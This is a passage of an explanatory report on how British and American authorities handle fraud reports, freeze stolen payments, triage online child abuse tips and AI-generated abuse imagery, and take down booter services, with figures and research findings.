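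The 180,000 outcomes include letters explaining why police have closed a case, with advice on avoiding fraud in future, whereas an outcome in criminal statistics normally means something like a charge or a caution. At 320,000 reports a year, about 160,000 people would report a fraud in six months, so roughly everybody who reported probably got an answer, allowing for some cybercrime victims and some older reports in the total. That matters to people who might once have waited months for a letter, but the figure does not show how many of them had an investigation.

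The minister said forces were receiving more cases than in January 2025, but that there was no data yet on the proportion they were taking forward. In 2018, that proportion varied from 10% to 100% between forces. After a London Assembly hearing in March 2026, Rowe wrote in *Fraud questions for London* that the Metropolitan Police receives 40% of the demand from Report Fraud and that too many cases still end in no further action. If the new service sends more cases to fraud teams that have not grown, the backlog will move from the bureau to the forces, or the forces will close more cases without further action.

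Saving 32 days should still help investigators, even though it shortens a 626-day wait for a charge by only about 5%, because banks are most likely to find money still in the account, and records are most likely to still exist, in the first few days. In its first weeks the service helped victims recover £1.8 million. That is small compared with the £3.5 billion in losses that victims reported in a year, but the people who got money back might otherwise have got nothing.

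It is too early to look for more convictions from Report Fraud. At the current average, a fraud reported on the day the service opened would reach a charge in late August 2027. The Home Office plans to finish changing how forces record fraud offences and outcomes by the end of that year, so the first meaningful figures for Report Fraud may be hard to compare with those for Action Fraud.

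## The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center: counting crime and freezing payments

The United States had a national center for reporting online crime well before Britain did. The FBI opened the Internet Fraud Complaint Center in May 2000, the month the Love Bug spread, and later widened its scope and renamed it the Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. It has received more than 10 million complaints. The FBI uses them to publish yearly figures on cybercrime and, since 2018, has also used them to freeze stolen money before offenders can withdraw it.

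### What happens to a complaint

Victims fill in a form at ic3.gov, often because their local police told them to. They describe the incident in their own words and do not have to say what kind of crime it was. Analysts then assign a crime type and adjust the reported loss where necessary. They may also search public sources for more about the suspect.

IC3 groups related complaints and passes them to FBI field offices and to local, state and foreign police "for potential investigation", in the words of an FBI brochure. The agency that receives the file decides whether to pursue it, much as police forces in England and Wales do with fraud reports, so filing a complaint does not itself open an investigation. The FBI's headline figures cover only complaints and losses, so outsiders cannot work out what share of complaints leads to an investigation or an arrest.

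Grouping complaints does help when one offender has victims in many places. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes a call-centre network in Noida, near Delhi, that defrauded more than 600 Americans. IC3 complaints linked the network to over $48.7 million in losses, which encouraged India's Central Bureau of Investigation to pursue it, and officers arrested six people in December 2025. A month earlier, police in California and elsewhere had arrested alleged members of another network after complaints pointed to more than 500 victims. The FBI chose these cases as success stories, so they do not show how often grouping complaints leads to arrests.

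### What a million complaints measure

In its first years IC3 received about 2,000 complaints a month, according to the FBI. It now receives nearly 3,000 a day.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million | $790 |
| 2010 | 303,809 | about $1 billion | about $3,500 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | about $1 billion | about $3,500 |
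| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,699 |

Complaints rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025. Crime could have risen by 27%, or it could have stayed the same while the share of victims who complained rose from, say, 10% to 12.7%. The FBI runs awareness campaigns to encourage reporting, and N.C. Cooperative Extension's *FBI Marks 25 Years of Cybercrime* (2026) attributes part of the long-term increase to a more informed public.

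The number of complaints can also fall for reasons unrelated to crime. The center received fewer in 2015 than in 2010, even though Americans were surely spending more time and money online. Phishing complaints dropped by 36% between 2023 and 2025, although phishing itself probably did not become less common.

Losses grew much faster than complaints. They were five times as high in 2025 as in 2020, mainly because the average loss almost quadrupled, while consumer prices rose by only about a quarter. This is partly because of the growth of investment fraud, in which offenders persuade people to put their savings into fake schemes, often in cryptocurrency. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints in 2025 but 41% of losses. Its losses averaged $118,500 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for phishing. Investment complaints rose by 52% in a single year, which would have raised the overall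 average even if every other kind of fraud had stayed the same.

Someone who lost $118,500 is probably more likely to complain than someone who lost $50, so greater awareness may have inflated the loss figures less than the number of complaints. Shame may have the opposite effect, since some victims of large frauds tell nobody.

Some of the totals are clearly too low. IC3 recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 with losses of $32 million, or less than $9,000 each, for a crime that can shut down a hospital. The figure usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and it omits attacks that companies reported directly to an FBI field office. Repeat complaints push the totals up, as do complaints from abroad, which accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the total losses.

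The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports. It put investment-scam losses at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI's figure was $8.6 billion. Adding the two could count some losses twice, because victims may report to both agencies.

### Why there is no reliable national count

In England and Wales, an annual victim survey estimates fraud without relying on reports from victims. The American equivalent, the National Crime Victimization Survey, interviews about 240,000 people a year but focuses on street crime and burglary. From July 2001 to July 2004 it included questions about computer crime but did not count the incidents. The National Academies found that the survey's main reports for those years do not appear to have used the answers. Supplements have since covered identity theft six times,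 most recently in 2021, but fraud only once, in 2017. The United States therefore has no yearly survey to show whether crime has risen when complaints to IC3 rise.

Police statistics also miss much internet crime. State and local police send the FBI details of crimes through the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which since the mid-2010s has let officers record hacking and identity theft as separate offences and enter "cyberspace" as the location of a crime. Officers used these options for 121,439 of the 11.2 million incidents in the 2022 data, or 1.1%. IC3 was receiving about six times that number of complaints a year.

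About a third of agencies sent no data in the new format in 2021 or 2022. Participating agencies used the codes inconsistently, and some officers listed cyberspace as the location of assaults, which the FBI's rules do not allow. Other crimes, such as ransomware attacks, are awkward to enter. An officer can record a ransomware attack as extortion, with a computer as the tool and cyberspace as the location, but the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America* notes that this does not seem to be common.

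Federal agencies have similar problems. The Government Accountability Office, which had criticised the government's Love Bug warnings under its earlier name, examined 12 of them in *Reporting Mechanisms Vary, and Agencies Face Challenges in Developing Metrics* (2023). The agencies had no common definition of cybercrime and no central place to collect data on it. Some case systems required agents to enter a code for cybercrime, others made it optional, and two relied on free text. The Drug Enforcement Administration had no specific field for it. Eight of the 12 agencies said the extent or impact of cybercrime was inherently difficult to measure, and seven said the lack of a shared definition made it harder to produce common figures.

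Cybercrime is hard to count partly because agencies mostly classify cases by the law broken, whereas "cybercrime" describes a method. The same online fraud can be recorded as cybercrime by one agency and wire fraud by another. Victims are also hard to count. If hackers steal a company's records on a million customers, a statistician could reasonably count one victim or a million.

### The law of 2022 and what the FBI has done since

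Congress tried to solve the problem with the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act, passed in May 2022. The act gave the Justice Department 90 days to commission a classification of cybercrime from the National Academies, which would then have a year to produce it. The department also had to add a cybercrime category to the police statistics by May 2024. The act also required the victim survey to include cybercrime questions within 540 days and authorised $2 million for them.

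In April 2023, eight months after the first deadline, officials told the auditors that the agreement was still waiting for the Attorney General's approval. The Academies published their classification in April 2025, eleven months after the category was due.

The classification has six groups: attacks on machines, data or systems; fraud and other property crimes; non-sexual acts against individuals; sexual acts against individuals; acts against groups; and crimes in which technology was incidental. Police would record the group as a flag on the ordinary offence, as the earlier panel also proposed. IC3 similarly marks complaints that mention cryptocurrency or AI. Canadian police have flagged cybercrime in their national statistics since 2004, so the idea is workable, although reporting is mandatory in Canada and voluntary for American state and local police.

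The National Academies panel that wrote the classification described its view as a "respectful but firm push-back" against the Act, because a single new category or a few survey questions could not capture so broad a subject. The panel expected several sources to contribute partial estimates, and it recommended a clearinghouse, a designated body that would gather and compare the figures and set rules for counting. The clearinghouse could also settle whether victims should go to IC3 or to their local police. But the panel declined to name an agency for the job, partly to avoid imposing a large task without funding, and this left nobody responsible for carrying out the proposal.

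The FBI has since moved towards slowing changes to its police statistics. In June 2025 its advisory board backed a five-year pause on new proposals, lasting until spring 2030, according to the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), a newsletter for agencies that submit crime data. By October the recommendation was with the FBI director. The pause would not block changes required by federal law, so the FBI could still add the cybercrime category, but the newsletter's timetable to 2030 does not mention one. The only new offence it names is swatting, a hoax emergency call intended to send armed police to someone's home. IC3 also kept its own list of crime types in its 2025 report, published a year after the Academies' proposal.

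The bureau has a reasonable case for caution. Its board has recommended more than 30 changes since 2019, and thousands of agencies have to update their software each time. The board recommended a yes-or-no entry for drones in June 2022, but the FBI did not add it to the manual until June 2025, and agencies have until 2029 to adopt that version. On the same schedule, a cybercrime flag recommended in 2026 would not be in use everywhere until 2033.

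Police asked for better data on electronic crime in the needs study published in 2000. The incident system still has its old question about computer use, but the only examples in the FBI's current manual are of drivers who were texting. Police now have separate codes for hacking and identity theft, as well as IC3's yearly figures. These would have helped the chiefs of 1999 show that the problem was large. But IC3's annual report breaks complaints down by state, and a sheriff like the one in Moloney's study needs figures for a single county.

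### Freezing a transfer

IC3's complaints have been more useful for recovering money. In 2018 the FBI set up the Recovery Asset Team, which contacts banks on behalf of victims using a procedure it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

1. The victim asks their own bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the full transaction details.
2. If the complaint meets certain criteria, the team asks the bank that received the money to freeze the account.
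3. If the money has already moved to another account and the team learns where, it asks the next bank to freeze it as well.
4. If the money has gone abroad, the team works with the Treasury's financial crime agency, FBI staff in embassies and foreign police.
5. The receiving bank tells the team how much is left and holds it. The banks or a court then still have to return the money.

The procedure can work before anyone has identified the offender, and it does not require an arrest or extradition. If the offender has not already emptied the account, a bank can hold the money long before a formal request for evidence would produce anything.

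Three cases from 2025 show what the team adds. In August a couple buying a home sent over $449,000 to an offender posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After they filed a complaint, the team reached the receiving bank, which confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

In March an older victim in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in a similar scam. The team had the account frozen and found that other victims had paid into it. Its owner was himself the victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the team contacted officials there. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze that followed the Missouri report, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able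 to recall it.

### What the 58% leaves out

In 2025 the team started the procedure in 3,900 incidents. Offenders had tried to take $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, which the FBI reports as a 58% success rate. Banks froze $507 million in 3,574 domestic cases and $172 million in 326 international ones. The international cases were 8% of the total but accounted for a quarter of the money frozen, perhaps because the team pursues mainly large transfers abroad.

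The 58% rate covers only cases that the team considered suitable and acted on, so a victim who files a complaint should not expect those odds. There were fewer than four such cases for every 1,000 complaints, and the amount frozen equaled about 3% of all reported losses. Many of the complaints that did not meet the criteria probably arrived too late.

The success rate is also a share of money rather than of victims. If banks froze one transfer of $10 million and missed nine of $100,000, the rate would be 92%, although nine of the ten victims had lost all the money they sent. Large transfers may explain why the rate ranged from 31% to 100% across sectors of critical infrastructure, some of which probably had few cases.

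Older people benefited less. The team started the procedure in 642 incidents involving victims aged 60 or over and got half of the $65 million at stake frozen. People in that age group reported losing $7.7 billion in the year, so the team used the procedure on less than 1% of their reported losses.

The biggest gap is probably cryptocurrency. Complaints that mentioned it accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all reported losses. When a victim sends cryptocurrency straight to an offender's digital wallet, there is no receiving bank to call. Bank account takeovers are also a problem because offenders can send 50 or more payments to different banks at once, and the team has to chase each one.

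For cryptocurrency investment fraud, the FBI therefore tries to reach victims before they send more money. Since January 2024, agents in Operation Level Up have used IC3 data to identify people who are being defrauded and warn them. They notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though the figure depends on guesses about how much they would otherwise have sent. One woman had been about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

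## Online child sexual abuse: more leads than police could follow

Fraud investigators rely on victims to come forward, but sexually abused children seldom do. Of the 21.3 million reports that the main American tipline for online child abuse received in 2025, about 5,700 came directly from a victim. Police have instead received leads from seized business records and from the platforms where offenders share images, and since about 2000 they have had far more leads than they could investigate.

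### Operation Ore

In August 1999 American agents raided Landslide Productions, a company in Fort Worth, Texas, run by Thomas Reedy and his wife. Landslide took card payments for about 3,000 websites. Most of its business was pornography, but some of the sites sold images of child abuse. A jury convicted Reedy in January 2000, and investigators turned to the 35,000 names in his database. The FBI sent the foreign names to police in their countries. The British list had 7,272 names, according to the BBC's *Paedophile net*, and British police investigated them in Operation Ore.

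The Register (2004) reported that the list was a little shorter than it looked because some names appeared twice and some people had died or left the country. It was still far too long to investigate all at once, so the National Crime Squad divided it into three groups. The first, of about 1,200, contained convicted paedophiles and people with access to children. The second contained people in positions of authority, such as police officers, and the third contained everyone else. Local forces ran the investigations and received the first group's details first. In some forces the fraud squad took the work because its officers knew most about the internet.

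The first raids came in May 2002, almost three years after the one in Texas, and led to 36 arrests. Officers did not reach Jeremy Clifford, a Watford businessman, until October 2003, more than four years after the Texas raid. By then the operation was well known. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert who gave evidence in many of the trials, told the BBC that police had publicised the database too early and then found suspects deleting files.

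Forces were slow partly because few officers could do the work. If examining one suspect's computers took 15 hours, examining those of everyone on the list would have taken about 66 people a year. A think tank found in 2004 that only about 1,000 of the country's 140,000 police officers had even basic training in handling digital evidence, and those with more advanced skills also had to work on murders and frauds. Police were still asking for more resources in spring 2004. Forces got a system for sharing cases only after the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre (CEOP), a new national body, took over coordination in April 2006.

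CEOP's final count was 1,837 convictions and 710 cautions, and it said the operation had protected 154 children from abuse.

### The dispute over stolen cards

A name on the list meant that somebody had used that person's card to pay Landslide. Website owners received 65% of each customer's fee, but if the card turned out to be stolen, Reedy had to repay the money. A dishonest owner could therefore make money by signing up stolen cards to his own site. The investigative journalist Duncan Campbell found evidence that some had done so. Suspicious payments had put Landslide out of business shortly before the raid.

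Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, said British police had neither looked for nor understood the evidence of wholesale card fraud. CEOP replied that a small number of people on the list might have been fraud victims but that none had faced prosecution (Small and Paton, 2007, *Operation Ore defended*).

Clifford's case is hard to reconcile with that reply. Somebody had used his card to pay Landslide five times, and he said he was a victim of identity theft. Detectives found ten thumbnail images on a computer he had sold, but a forensic expert later concluded that they had probably arrived in pop-up adverts without his knowledge. Prosecutors dropped the case after 18 months. By then he was severely depressed, and his business failed. In 2010 he won £30,000 in damages and more than £750,000 in costs from Hertfordshire Constabulary for malicious prosecution. The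 musician Robert Del Naja, another victim of card fraud, waited a month for police to clear him while newspapers covered his arrest.

The page *Operation Ore* on Campbell's website goes much further, describing most of the suspects whose computers he examined as victims of card fraud or people who had done little more than look at legal pornography. But he was working as an expert witness, and defendants who hire one usually deny the charge. CEOP said in 2007 that 93% of the people it counted as successfully held to account had admitted guilt. An unknown number may have accepted a caution to avoid a public trial, but this is unlikely to explain most of the admissions.

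The card records mattered most in 161 cases in which police found no abuse images and prosecutors charged the suspect with inciting the Reedys to distribute them. CEOP's chief executive, Jim Gamble, said that to the best of his knowledge all of these cases had relied on more than a card number.

The ranking was a sensible guide to risk, since a teacher with access to children could do more harm than a man living alone, but it ignored the strength of the evidence. A teacher whose card had been stolen went into the first group, and an arrest could ruin him before anyone had examined his computer. According to press reports in 2009, as many as 39 suspects had killed themselves.

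American investigators were more selective with the same database, making 144 searches and about 100 arrests. That probably spared some innocent people, but it must also have meant that many offenders were not pursued. Gamble said American colleagues admired the British totals.

### The American task forces

The United States had started building local capacity before the Landslide raid. In 1998 the Justice Department created the Internet Crimes Against Children programme, which now has 61 regional task forces. Federal money pays for a core team in each task force. The team trains other agencies, helps with investigations and passes cases to affiliated local departments, whose officers can make the arrests. A small-town force can therefore handle such a case without its own specialist unit.

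The task forces trained 71,000 people in 2023, including police officers and prosecutors. Recent federal training covers core skills, digital forensics and officer wellness, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. Wellness training is needed because seized footage can keep distressing officers after they have watched it. One detective who had worked on Ore was reminded of victims' screams in the footage whenever a child cried out in the street.

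Federal funding for the task forces has always been modest. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, puts it at $40.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The task forces received 670,491 usable reports from the national tipline that year, so federal grants provided about $61 per report, on top of whatever local agencies spent. The federal notice for 2025 offered $34.0 million for the 61 grants, with a maximum of $1,042,765 each (HigherGov, *OJJDP FY25 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) Task Force Program*, 2025). The Los Angeles police received the maximum (Los Angeles Police Commission, *Transmittal of the Application and Supplemental Grant Award*, 2026). If the 2023 and 2025 figures cover the same grants, funding fell by about a sixth.

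Britain built up its effort later, but by March 2026 police were arresting nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse and safeguarding more than 1,200 children, according to Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency. Her figures appear in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), a release from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds abuse images and works to remove them. At that rate, police arrest as many people in less than three months as they convicted or cautioned in the whole of Operation Ore.

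### How a platform's report reaches an officer

The American tipline, the CyberTipline, also dates from 1998. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a mostly government-funded nonprofit, runs it. Federal law requires American platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but does not require them to search for it. Many do search, usually with software that recognises known images.

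A platform sends NCMEC the file, along with whatever information it has about the account. NCMEC staff label the content, look for signs that a child is in immediate danger, and try to work out where the user is. They then pass the report to a task force, a federal agency or police abroad. A task force can investigate the report, hand it to a local department or close it.

Reports rose from 1.1 million in 2014 to 36.2 million in 2023. They fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms could now bundle reports of the same viral image, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Far fewer reports reach American police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports, of which only 9% concerned users in the United States, and NCMEC could tie 1.9 million to a particular state. More than 10% of the platforms' reports contained too little information to locate the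 offence. NCMEC marked 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

The 53,000 urgent reports are the easy part of triage. Officers have much more trouble with the rest.

### Why officers struggle to rank the reports

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff from platforms and NCMEC. They concluded that the volume of reports was only part of the problem. Two reports can look almost identical, each showing one person uploading one image, but investigating one may lead nowhere while investigating the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child. One report of a single upload led to five arrests, including the arrest of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

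Officers therefore rank reports using the information available, a process one officer called more of an art than a science. Many start with people they already know of, such as registered sex offenders, or with teachers and others in positions of trust, much as the National Crime Squad did in 2002. But many reports contain no real name, and one interviewee argued that people unknown to the police might deserve a higher priority than known offenders, because nobody is watching them.

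Platforms make the job harder when they leave fields blank. Some platforms report old images that people share as jokes or in outrage, but don't tick the box that marks them as memes. These images are still illegal, so the platform must report them and an officer often has to process them. One local officer called 90% of his reports "garbage", even after his task force had filtered them. An officer in a well-resourced department thought very few of his were useless, perhaps partly because he had more time to follow them up.

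American constitutional law adds further delay. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government or acts as its agent, so constitutional limits on searches apply to it. In 2021 another ruled that officials need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the platform has viewed. Platforms often report files automatically, so an officer may need a warrant just to find out how serious a report is. The researchers heard of no judge refusing such a warrant. That could mean the step adds delay without stopping any unjustified searches, or that officers ask only when they have good grounds.

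The 2016 ruling also makes NCMEC wary of telling platforms what to report, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains. If NCMEC did so, a court might treat the platforms as government agents too and throw out their evidence.

A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about nine every working day. For each one, the detective has to decide whether there was a crime and whose case it is, which can take several subpoenas. An estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports sent to the task forces end in an arrest. More detectives would help only up to a point. One detective told researchers that he would also need people to carry out searches, interview suspects and examine devices, and that a single tip could become six months' work.

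Interviews are better evidence of what frustrates officers than of what they miss. Nobody knows what share of the reports that officers set aside would have led to a child in danger. A task force could estimate it by fully investigating a few hundred low-ranked reports chosen at random. Many of those investigations would use scarce time and lead nowhere, but without them officers have no way to test their ranking. Grossman and colleagues recommended a milder version, in which police and NCMEC would work with researchers to link reports to arrests and identified children.

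### What has changed since 2024

Two weeks after the Stanford study, the REPORT Act became law. It requires platforms to keep reported material for a year. The previous requirement was 90 days, and the material was often gone by the time officers reached a case. The act also dealt with some of the legal worries that had made cloud companies unwilling to work with NCMEC. In July 2024 an industry group made a guide to good reporting freely available. Pfefferkorn (2024) welcomed these steps in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* and noted that most had been in preparation before the study appeared.

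The same act made it mandatory, rather than optional, for platforms to report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Enticement reports reached 1.4 million. Some of these may be more urgent than a report of an old image, because the offender is still talking to the child. Congress gave officers more time for each case but also many more cases, without a matching increase in task force grants.

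All the task forces can now use a case management tool that NCMEC developed with the Justice Department and Meta, which lets officers sort their own queue and pass reports on. NCMEC named 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence, and said that reports from three of them, Amazon's AI service, Grindr and X.AI, improved markedly in early 2026. Meta, whose platforms have sent most of the reports, defended the quality of its reports in a letter to the Senate the same year.

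### The queue for devices

When police do identify a suspect, they usually seize phones and computers, which join a second queue to be examined. The Home Office points out that most crime now has a digital element, so abuse cases compete for examiners' time with almost every other kind of crime. Devices from abuse cases are only some of the roughly 20,000 waiting in England and Wales.

A queue of 20,000 devices would take two months to clear if laboratories examined 10,000 a month and ten months if they examined 2,000, so the figure alone does not show how long anyone waits. The wait matters most in abuse cases, because a suspect may be living with children while the evidence is in storage. It also matters to people like Clifford, who cannot clear their names until somebody examines the evidence.

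Triage software shortens the queue by matching the digital fingerprints of files on a device against lists of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at each copy. Copies are very common, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that platforms reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

Suppose a full examination takes 15 hours and a quick scan takes one. Examining 100 devices fully would take 1,500 hours. Scanning all of them and fully examining the 40 that contain known abuse images would take 700 hours. But if three of the other 60 held only new abuse images, police would probably return those three devices to their owners.

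Those three could be the most important. A scan for known images misses uncatalogued ones, including those a man takes of his own victim, and the children in them may not have been found. It also misses messages in which an adult grooms a child. Software that estimates whether a new picture shows a child can catch some of what the scan misses, though it overlooks some children and wrongly flags other pictures. Police.AI, the planned British testing centre, could usefully measure how often such tools clear a device that a full examination would not.

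### AI-generated material

Lists of known images are of little use against AI-generated abuse material because they don't include newly made pictures. NCMEC has counted reports linked to generative AI since 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports provide little information about offenders.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
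| Suspected abuse images in AI training data, reported by Amazon without usable details of an offender or victim | 1.1 million |
| Users possessing, making, altering or trying to make such material with AI | 182,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what happened | over 200,000 |
| Other abuse images found in training data | 12,000 |
| Other uses, such as abuse through chat | 3,000 |

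NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a total of about 400,000 without Amazon's reports. That is still six times the 2024 number, though part of the rise must come from companies looking harder. Companies also miss many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC staff labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated, while platforms had flagged just over 11,000, so an officer who relied on a platform's label would usually not know that a file was AI-generated.

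*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found 6,310 realistic AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The foundation counted 8,029 AI images and videos that year, 14% more than in 2024, but videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000. The 2026 figures suggest a return to growth, but they also depend on where analysts look. In 2025, AI images were 1% of all the abuse images the foundation recorded.

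British children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. They sent a removal service 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images involved AI.

Investigators used to be able to spot many synthetic images by their glossy, airbrushed look. That stopped working in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, because many of these images now look as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. Police may therefore spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist, or decide that a real child is synthetic and stop searching. The second mistake is far worse, so officers who are unsure should probably assume that the child is real, even though this adds to their backlog.

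Many images fall between real and fully synthetic, because offenders use AI to alter pictures of real children, including known victims of earlier abuse. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An AI-made image can therefore lead police to a child in danger, and setting all such material aside as fake would be a serious error. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reported that Childlight, a child safety institute, wants separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two.

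### The law on synthetic images

British prosecutors do not need to prove that the child in an image exists. The law treats an image that passes for a photograph as a photograph, and cartoons and other non-photographic images are illegal under a separate rule. Britain has also made it an offence to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Police can therefore act against someone who supplies such a tool without first tracing the images that others made with it. The foundation also wants the government to make companies test their models before release.

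American federal law covers computer-generated images that people cannot distinguish from those of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. But in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images on free speech grounds, so a defendant may have a constitutional argument if the child never existed.

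Courts did not have to answer that question in the early convictions. In November 2023 a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced a child psychiatrist to 40 years for offences that included using AI to alter images of real girls. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI to make abuse images from photographs of real children. Prosecutors in both cases relied on existing laws, and both men had also committed other serious offences against children.

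## Takedowns: disrupting services when arrests are out of reach

Reports of abuse images usually go to police in the country where the suspect lives, but people who sell hacking tools and attacks online often live in countries that will not extradite them. Their servers and web addresses may still be within reach, so police have come to rely on disruption instead of or alongside prosecution. Disruption means making crime harder, for example by seizing servers or freezing accounts.

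Many offenders now rent what they need from specialists, so closing one service can stop thousands of customers at once. Arresting a seller may just send his customers to a competitor.

### Attacks for hire

The best evidence on disruption concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Customers are often young. Some want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and pupils have used booters to interrupt online exams. Selling or buying an attack is illegal in most countries, though operators say their service is for testing how much traffic a server can take. One booter, vDOS, earned its operators more than $600,000 in two years.

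### How a joint operation works

The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police began the largest action against booters in December 2022 (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*).

It began with intelligence gathering. Researchers, some of whom later wrote the study, checked all working booters weekly and ranked them by number of attacks. Police bought test attacks to prove that the services were illegal.

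Police then needed legal authority in each country where they meant to act. American agents need a judge's warrant to seize a domain name, the address that people type to reach a website. Other countries' laws may not mention takedowns. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024), a prosecutor described having to consider where a server was, whether seizing one would be enough, and whether the action was proportionate. The booter operation avoided much of this work because American companies had registered 43 of the 49 domains. Police left one booter, whose domains and hosting were outside the United States, to local officers.

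On 14 December the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Seizing them all on one day gave operators little chance to move after seeing a rival disappear. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Police often time these operations for just before Christmas, when more people play games and attacks rise.

Finally, police sent messages to the customers. Anyone who visited a seized site saw a police notice. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered, and officers visited a few of those people at home. Police bought search adverts and posted in hackers' forums and chat channels. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the fake sites were meant to make customers wonder whether police also ran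 the next booter they joined. Such sites can raise concerns about entrapment, but these did not sell attacks.

### Measuring the falls in attacks

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied earlier police actions using two sets of data. One came from decoy servers that the researchers ran to record the intended targets of attacks. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured computers, which send much larger replies to the victim, and the decoys looked usable for this. The other was the running total of attacks that many booters display on their own websites.

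The researchers modelled the number of attacks expected each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays. They found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected level, each after a known event.

| Event | Average fall worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
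| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Because the researchers looked for the falls first and then matched them to events, some matches may be coincidences. Police and courts took about a dozen actions in the period, so a random dip would often have been close to one. Some events also overlap. The eight-week fall after the Mirai sentencing lasted until the FBI's December seizures, so attacks were already low when the FBI acted. The fall after the Hack Forums closure included a week in December 2016 when police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers.

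Differences between countries make it more plausible that takedowns affect the number of attacks. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the United States and much of Europe fell, but attacks on Russia did not change significantly. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for Dutch police leading the operation.

Between December 2017 and June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning British users who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on British targets began growing again within months after they ended. The comparison depends on most attackers choosing victims in their own country, which is plausible for gamers. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

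Vu and colleagues used four sources to measure attacks around the 2022–23 operation, including a security company's records and two networks of decoys. After the December 2022 seizures, attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks and then recovered. Attacks also dropped significantly in two of the four sources around Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, so the researchers treat 20–40% as an upper bound on the takedown's effect. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, with no clear effect on attacks.

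Some of the authors had helped the police, which could have made them generous, but their findings are not flattering.

A 30% fall lasting six weeks removes about 3.5% of a year's attacks. By the same arithmetic, the fall after the Hack Forums closure, which the forum's owner decided on after a phone call from an FBI agent, removed about 7.5%. These are small shares for operations that took months to prepare, though fewer attacks at Christmas matter to gaming companies and their customers.

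### What came back and what did not

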